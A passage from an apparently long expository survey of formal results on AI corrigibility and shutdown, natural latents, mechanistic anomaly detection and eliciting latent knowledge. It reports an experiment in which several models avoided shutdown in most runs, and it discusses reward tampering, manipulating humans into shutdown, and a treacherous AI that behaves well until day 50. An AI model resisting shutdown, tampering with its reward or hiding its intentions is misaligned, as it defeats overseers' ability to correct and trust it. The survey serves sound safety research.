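- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
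- It likes a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind swapping parts of a gamble that it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

The theorem is:

- *Button preference*: for every agent that meets these assumptions, if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If its preference is the other way round, it will reliably try to cause one.

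Thornley's argument is consistent with *Off-switch game*, where the robot prefers +10 with the button unpressed to 0 with it pressed and still leaves the button alone. In Thornley's argument, preventing a press changes only the probabilities of the two prospects. In the off-switch game, blocking the human also changes the unpressed prospect, which now includes the bad cases that the human would have stopped, so its value falls from 10 to −2.

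Thorstad uses a similar point against the theorem. His dog would prefer to eat something off the pavement, but drops it when told to. An AI might prefer to keep running but stop when asked, because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. The second case violates the theorem's assumption that the AI does not mind tampering with the button. Thorstad's argument depends on the AI caring at least somewhat about people's wishes, and whether training produces such AIs is part of the dispute.

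Thorstad also proposes a narrower statement, that an AI should shut down when asked, and should not try to prevent the request, in circumstances where its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that nobody has yet shown that it is difficult to build a competent AI that does this. In one experiment he discusses, thirteen leading models were given a series of maths problems and told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate was 2%. These results refute the claim that these models always accept shutdown by default, but the task involved no catastrophe.

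Thornley's theorem does not cover an agent with no preference either way. He proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, so an agent may prefer one five-step history to another but has no preference between a five-step history and a two-step one. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents towards this in grid worlds where they collect coins. They rewarded the agents for choosing at random between the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible given the length they chose. The agents learned to do both nearly optimally.

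Thorstad objects that an agent that chooses evenly between game lengths can give up a lot of reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, or two coins if it first extends the game to five steps. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two coins, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 1.5. If the longer game had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 50.5. With two possible lengths, the second agent never loses more than half the coins, but the possible loss grows with the number of lengths. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and doubts that it is justified until someone shows that shutdown resistance is a serious danger.

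Other designs change the AI's preferences differently. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends an AI that wants to be shut down, the opposite of the third desideratum. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm, but it might manipulate people into pressing the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to each choice and requires that the AI's preferences about shutdown and about everything else not depend on each other.

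### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the desiderata of Soares and colleagues, using a game like that of Garber and colleagues in which the AI can also send messages. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a higher-priority score always outweighs the lower ones.

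- *Five scores*: for every one-round game of this kind and every human policy, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant waits, sends only true messages and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20 and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.5. Weights of 143, 83, 82, 81 and 1, in the order above, satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +143, while acting or switching itself off scores −143. The task can change the score by at most 40, so the assistant waits even if it is certain that the human will decide wrongly.

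The theorem holds whatever the human does because waiting itself earns the highest reward. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the difficulty becomes measuring the five scores accurately, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine learning problem. Soares and colleagues argued against a similar approach in 2015. They reasoned that if an agent has a reason to mislead people, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception misses. Nayebi's assistant has some room to do this because, among true, low-impact messages, it sends whichever leads to the best result by its task score. If that score is wrong, it may choose the true messages most likely to win the human's approval.

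Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down gives no reward, and the agent can rewrite its own reward to more than twice the most it could get without tampering. Such an agent unsurprisingly prefers rewriting its reward to shutting down. The five scores are also added into a single number, so using five scores does not by itself avoid the problem. The proof for several rounds assumes that every later score stays within fixed limits, which excludes this kind of rewriting.

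The guarantee weakens over several rounds. Without further limits on the rewards, the weights are large enough only if the assistant discounts rewards by more than half each round. The bound on the probability of misbehaviour also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error in the learned scores by about 73,000.

Nayebi adds a guarantee that the assistant does people more good than harm, provided that g, the task utility of safe behaviour, is at least B, the largest value the task utility can take. Nayebi's definitions prevent g from exceeding B, so the condition holds only if every safe round earns the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

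Checking a finished AI instead cannot work in every case. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such an algorithm would also decide whether any given program ever halts. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi claims that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. As worded, this seems too strong. An environment could pick a circuit's input at random, and the agent could break the rules exactly when the circuit outputs 1. The algorithm would then decide in randomised polynomial time whether any given circuit can output 1, which few complexity theorists believe is possible.

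### Why the versions do not imply each other

An agent can satisfy the condition in *Off-switch game* without behaving like Nayebi's assistant, and vice versa. The robot in the off-switch game maximises the human's expected utility, so it drives on when the toddler presses the button, while Nayebi's assistant stops. In an example from one of Nayebi's proofs, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human always approves. An assistant that always waits for the human's decision ends up with −2, while a robot that knows these numbers and maximises the human's utility switches itself off.

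*Indifference* and *Safe interruptibility* both describe an agent that acts as if nobody will stop it, but neither implies the other. *Indifference* does not imply *Safe interruptibility* because the indifferent agent builds the arm that presses the button after tails. A Q-learning agent that has finished learning has no reason to build it, because it values each outcome as it would be without the interruption, and the coin still lands tails half the time. The converse fails because *Indifference* applies from the agent's first choice, while a learner that is safely interruptible in the long run may still avoid interruptions early in training, like the robot that people stopped on its first twenty trips.

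Accepting shutdown and doing good are also independent. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt count an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility is not negative. By that standard, an agent that disables its switch and then does something slightly useful solves the problem, although it violates the first two desiderata. The assistant that waits and ends up with −2 meets the desiderata that apply to one round but does not solve the problem.

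| Version | Objects and main assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixed score for shutting down removes the incentives to cause or prevent a press | Utility maximisers; manipulation is possible at a small cost | Refuted |
| *Indifference* | Utility maximisers in a three-step model | Proved |
| The indifferent agent meets all five desiderata | The same | Refuted |
| Some agent meets all five desiderata | A different agent model | Proved for that model, according to the 2019 paper |
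| *Safe interruptibility* of Q-learning | A learning algorithm; interruptions change its actions and are limited in frequency; holds in the long run | Proved |
| *Off-switch game* | One round; the robot shares the human's goals; the human is rational and knows the action's value | Proved |
| The same, for a human who sometimes errs | The robot may be more confident than the human is reliable | Refuted |
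| *Equal knowledge* | One round; rational human; the AI has no private information | Proved |
| *Private information* | The same, but each side may know something the other does not | Refuted |
| An agent that prefers to keep running leaves the button alone | Thornley's six assumptions | Refuted by *Button preference* |
| Agents with preferences only between histories of equal length accept shutdown at little cost to performance | Tested on small agents in grid worlds | Open |
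| A competent AI can be built that shuts down on request whenever it would otherwise cause a catastrophe | Depends on what training makes an AI care about | Open |
| *Five scores* | One round; any human; exact scores; waiting earns the largest reward | Proved |
| The same over many rounds, with more good than harm | Learned scores with some error | Open |
| One algorithm can tell whether any given agent will ever resist | All agents and environments, with no time limit | Refuted |

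## Refuted statements and intuitions nobody has managed to state

When someone refutes a formal statement, its supporters can look for a similar statement that is true, but the new one may no longer express the original intuition. Both happened with natural latents, a formal version of the idea that different minds arrive at the same concepts. For other intuitions, nobody has yet come up with a statement that could be refuted.

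### Concepts that different minds would share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different latent variables (unobserved quantities such as temperature). They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, so that a translation between them exists.

Suppose a room is hot or cold with equal probability, and we take two batches of 25 thermometer readings. Each reading is independently wrong 10% of the time. Whether the room is hot is then a natural latent for the two batches, because it satisfies two conditions at least approximately:

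- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, neither batch gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: each batch alone gives as much information about the latent as both together.

*Mediation* holds exactly because the errors are independent. *Redundancy* holds approximately. The majority of a batch is wrong less than twice in ten million, so one batch leaves less than 0.000004 bits of uncertainty about the room's temperature, on average. With a single reading in each batch, the second reading would add about 0.21 bits of information, and the temperature would be a poor natural latent.

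Suppose another agent has no concept of temperature and explains the same readings with some latent M that satisfies *Mediation*. Given M, the two batches are independent, yet each nearly determines whether the room is hot. Two independent variables can't both determine the same fact unless it is already settled, so M must nearly determine whether the room is hot. The uncertainty M leaves is at most M's mediation error plus the uncertainties the two batches leave, which total less than 0.000008 bits here. M may also contain other information, such as the positions of the air molecules.

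### Exact and approximate versions

The translation argument needs a deterministic latent, meaning one that each batch nearly determines. *Redundancy* is a weaker condition that also allows stochastic latents, such as the room's temperature paired with the result of a private coin toss. *Redundancy* still holds for this pair because neither batch gives any information about the coin, but no other agent's latent could reveal how the coin landed.

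Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that this freedom doesn't matter, and the claim has two versions:

- *Exact*: for every pair of variables, if some latent satisfies both conditions exactly, then some deterministic latent does too.
- *Approximate*: there is a constant C such that, for every pair of variables and every latent whose errors add up to ε, some deterministic latent has errors that add up to at most Cε.

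*Exact* is true and fairly easy to prove. If both conditions hold exactly, any two batches that can occur together must give the same probabilities for the latent. The possible pairs therefore fall into separate blocks, and the block label is a deterministic latent.

But *Exact* hardly ever applies. If readings are wrong 10% of the time, one batch could read hot throughout while the other reads cold throughout. Every pair of batch readings is possible, so there is only one block, and a latent that satisfies *Redundancy* exactly must be independent of the readings. Such a latent fails *Mediation*, because the batches are correlated. Thermometers that were never wrong would avoid the problem, but for real ones we need *Approximate*. The constant C in *Approximate* has to come before the other quantifiers, because a C chosen separately for each latent could be as large as necessary.

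### A false lemma

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of *Approximate* in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It used a lemma from their earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. To resample a latent, we look at only one of the two variables and draw a new value of the latent from its probabilities given that variable. That variable now contains everything there is to know about the new latent. The lemma is about the other variable:

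- *Resampling*: if both redundancy errors of a latent are at most ε, the resampled latent has one redundancy error of zero and another of at most 9ε.

The errors here are KL divergences between the true probabilities and those that would hold if the condition were exact. The proof had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
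2. For tiny errors, approximate the KL divergence by a squared geometric distance.
3. Go from the start to the end in three moves, each of length at most √ε. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the second step while working through the argument to improve its constant. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but blanking shrinks both without changing their ratio. If one probability is 100 times the other, the KL divergence stays about 2.2 times the approximation, however small both become.

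They also found a counterexample to the lemma itself, with a ratio above 10 instead of 9, and further examples showed that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. These examples involve extremely small probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical search but dismissed them as rounding errors, as Gillen and Harwood did at first.

A building with two fire alarms gives a counterexample. The kitchen alarm sounds on one day in a trillion, and half of its alarms are false. The lobby alarm sounds exactly when there is a fire. Let the latent be whether there is a fire. It satisfies *Mediation* exactly, and the lobby alarm determines it. The only error comes from the kitchen alarm, which leaves one bit of uncertainty on one day in a trillion, or 10⁻¹² bits on average.

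Now resample the latent from the kitchen alarm. Whenever that alarm sounds, a fair coin decides whether the new latent has the value "fire". If we know only that the lobby alarm is silent, the probability of "fire" is about one in four trillion. If we then learn that the kitchen alarm is sounding, the probability jumps to one half. The new redundancy error is about 10.3 × 10⁻¹² bits, more than nine times the old one. Making the alarms a million times rarer adds about 5 to this ratio, so no constant could replace the 9. (The lemma assumed that every combination of values has some probability, but giving the missing combinations a far smaller one barely changes these figures.)

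The example refutes *Resampling* but not *Approximate*, because the original latent was already deterministic. The lemma's failure left *Approximate* without a proof, and at the time Wentworth thought there was a greater than 80% chance that a large part of the theory had a fatal flaw.

### Changing the measure of error

About two weeks later, Lorell (2025) proved a similar lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, measuring error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. This is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their 50:50 mixture. It equals the information, in bits, that one sample gives about which of the two distributions it came from, so it is at most 1.

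The square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the argument by successive moves needs no approximation. If the three original errors are all ε, the resampled latent has one redundancy error of zero, and its other redundancy error and its mediation error are each at most 9ε. In the alarm example, if the kitchen alarm sounds with probability p, the relevant error goes from about 0.31p to about 0.28p, however small p is.

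One comment on Lorell's post suggests why the measures differ. The KL divergence averages over the original distribution, so it ignores combinations that never occur there, such as the latent being "fire" while the lobby alarm is silent. Resampling makes this combination possible, and the lemma then averages over the new distribution. Wentworth and Lorell proved a different statement that keeps the KL divergence. If we apply both redundancy conditions in turn, the KL divergence of the original distribution from the result is at most the sum of the two original errors. This theorem averages only over the original distribution, and it doesn't imply that the resampled latent is a good natural latent, which the lemma was meant to show.

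The new measure is a legitimate repair only if there is a reason to use it besides the fact that the theorem holds. Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth weren't sure they should switch and wanted a more solid justification for whichever measure they chose. Another commenter defended the KL divergence as the principled choice because it measures how much worse the wrong model is at compressing or predicting events. The intuition was that different minds settle on the same concepts because those concepts predict well, so a measure of how much prediction suffers fits it closely.

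Suppose a storm comes on 1% of days, and a model gives it a probability of one in a trillion. The KL divergence of the truth from the model is about 0.32 bits a day, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.005 bits. If the model's probability falls to one in 10²⁴, the KL divergence rises to 0.72 bits and the Jensen-Shannon divergence barely changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never more than half the KL divergence, so Lorell's theorem covers every latent that the false lemma covered, but its conclusion is weaker. That conclusion is enough for someone who wants to know whether samples would reveal a difference between two models, but not for someone who worries about a model that gives almost no probability to a rare disaster.

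Wentworth and Lorell also considered measuring only errors in predictions about the observed variables. This would have made the statement trivially true for the redundancy conditions. The distribution that satisfies a redundancy condition matches the original on the observed variables by construction, so every latent would have an error of zero.

### A proof without the lemma

Defining *approximate* did not require a new measure. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) reported that they had searched for counterexamples to the conjecture and found none. When both variables have two values, the best deterministic latent they found had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values, the highest ratio they found was about 1.79. They could almost prove the conjecture for variables that each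 have two equally likely values.

In August 2026 Lorell published a proof of *Approximate* for all finite variables, with the original KL errors and C = 1,771. He had spent about a month writing it in Lean with language models. Someone who had independently formalised the conjecture confirmed that the proof settles their version too. Other people have since brought the constant below 7, and a computer-assisted calculation on a larger distribution puts it above 2, higher than the small cases had suggested. Lorell didn't try to explain his proof in prose, and people working on the problem still hope for a shorter one that makes clear why the statement is true.

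A slightly stronger version is false. It requires the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, instead of limiting only the total error. A counterexample uses two thermometers that agree 90% of the time, and a latent that shows one thermometer's reading 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has slightly less mediation error than a constant, so a constant no longer qualifies. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, compared with 0.0047 bits for the stochastic latent. Showing the reading less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

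*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) found that the premise that the two agents make the same predictions also can't simply be weakened to "nearly the same". Suppose two people watch someone send a random million-bit file. One is nearly sure that the received file will be a perfect copy, the other is nearly sure that it will be unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet the whole file is a natural latent for the first person and a constant is one for the second, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits, and a longer file would increase that difference while the KL divergence stayed at about 50 bits.

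This example also depends on how disagreement is measured. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two people disagree almost as much as possible, since a single transfer would nearly always reveal whose prediction was right. By that measure, the example doesn't meet the premise that they nearly agree.

### Good outputs for the wrong reasons

Researchers hope to use mechanistic anomaly detection to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He thinks it would solve reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can do something else later, but he says he can't begin to explain how it would work. The center has mostly put the idea on hold, although many of his colleagues are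 still optimistic.

A conjecture would presumably have this form: for every model that behaved well on its training inputs, an efficient detector given an explanation of this good behaviour flags nearly every later input on which the model behaves badly, and few others. "Explanation" is undefined here, much as "mechanistic" is in the matching sampling principle. The detector should flag an input when the explanation no longer accounts for what the model does, but that condition is also undefined.

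Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, discussed this condition in an interview with Daniel Filan. They considered an AI that is trained for 40 days, checks the date every day, and behaves well until day 50, when it turns on people. Xu argued that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" was always true. On day 50 it is false, so the explanation fails and the detector raises a flag, even if nobody can tell what the AI is about to do.

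This suggests a testable definition, which flags an input whenever an internal check gives a result it never gave in training. Xu expects few false alarms when new inputs come from the training distribution. For one yes-or-no check and a million training inputs, the probability of a flag on the next input is at most about one in a million, because each of the million and one inputs is equally likely to be the odd one out. With 1,000 checks the limit is 0.1%. With a billion checks the calculation gives no limit, so the guarantee depends on which of a network's internal quantities count as checks.

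However we define a check, changes in the inputs will cause false alarms. An AI trained before 2024 might contain a check that the year is earlier than 2024, which would trigger a flag on New Year's Day 2024. This check has the same form as the one for day 50, so a detector that looks only at whether a check's result has changed must flag both or neither.

Xu hoped that a less literal notion of mechanism would help, so that the detector would not flag an AI that learned to add small numbers and now adds larger ones by the same method. Filan replied that a description general enough to cover how people deal with new problems may also cover treachery. An AI that always waits until it can take over, and then does, is following the same plan on day 3 and on day 50. The detector flags everything if the description is as detailed as possible, because every input involves something new, and nothing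 if it is as general as possible, because the model is always just running its program. Nobody has a rule for choosing a level in between.

### What a model knows

In 2021, the center posed an earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which has a different undefined term. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show, and someone tampers with the cameras so that they show people alive and well when they are dead. The model's internal state may encode the tampering and the deaths while the model correctly predicts the footage. The problem is to train a reporter, a system that reads the model's internal state and answers questions truthfully.

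People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. Training might produce a reporter that reports what the model knows, or one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the cameras are reliable, so more examples of that kind can't distinguish them. To state that training should produce the first reporter, we have to define what it means for a model to know something.

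Suppose we say that a model knows a fact if some function computes the fact from the model's internal state. This definition needs a limit on how much computation the function can use, but the meaning of "knows" doesn't determine where to set it. With no limit, a model that stores the product of two huge secret primes, as in Barnes's debate example, would count as knowing both primes, although it has no feasible way to find them. With a strict limit, a model that stores a fact in an awkward code would count as ignorant of it, even if it uses the fact constantly.

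Natural latents guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts, but they only bound its average error. If tampering happens once in a million times and the footage always looks normal, the cameras leave only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about whether the people are alive. A translation could therefore meet the error bound and still be wrong every time somebody tampers with the cameras.

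Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid defining what a model "knows". In training, the footage shows living people because the people are alive. After the tampering, it shows them because someone has altered the cameras. Detecting this change of reason would not require establishing what the model believed, but it would require a definition of "the same reason".

### Whether to leave the idea informal

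One could argue that researchers should leave such ideas informal for now. Xu and Filan made progress without definitions. They separated the case where new inputs resemble the training inputs from the harder case where they don't, and collected examples that a definition would have to handle. Formalising too early can also commit people to the wrong definition. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on *Approximate*, then had to ask whether they had chosen the right measure of error. One of the people who later worked on the proof doubted that the result mattered much to the wider research programme.

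The reply is that an informal claim is hard to refute. Whenever Filan offers a counterexample, a defender can switch to a level of description at which the mechanism has changed or stayed the same, whichever the claim requires. *Resampling* was precise enough for two outsiders to refute it within two months, and its failure led to several statements that people have since proved. Winer takes a similar view of a related task, finding structure in a model and describing it to an estimator. He says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

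A researcher could formalize small cases without a general definition of mechanism, for example by writing a program with a stated list of 1,000 checks and stipulating that these are its mechanisms. The limit of 0.1% on false alarms is then a theorem. This would make clear that the detector needs the list, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone can find the right list for a trained network.
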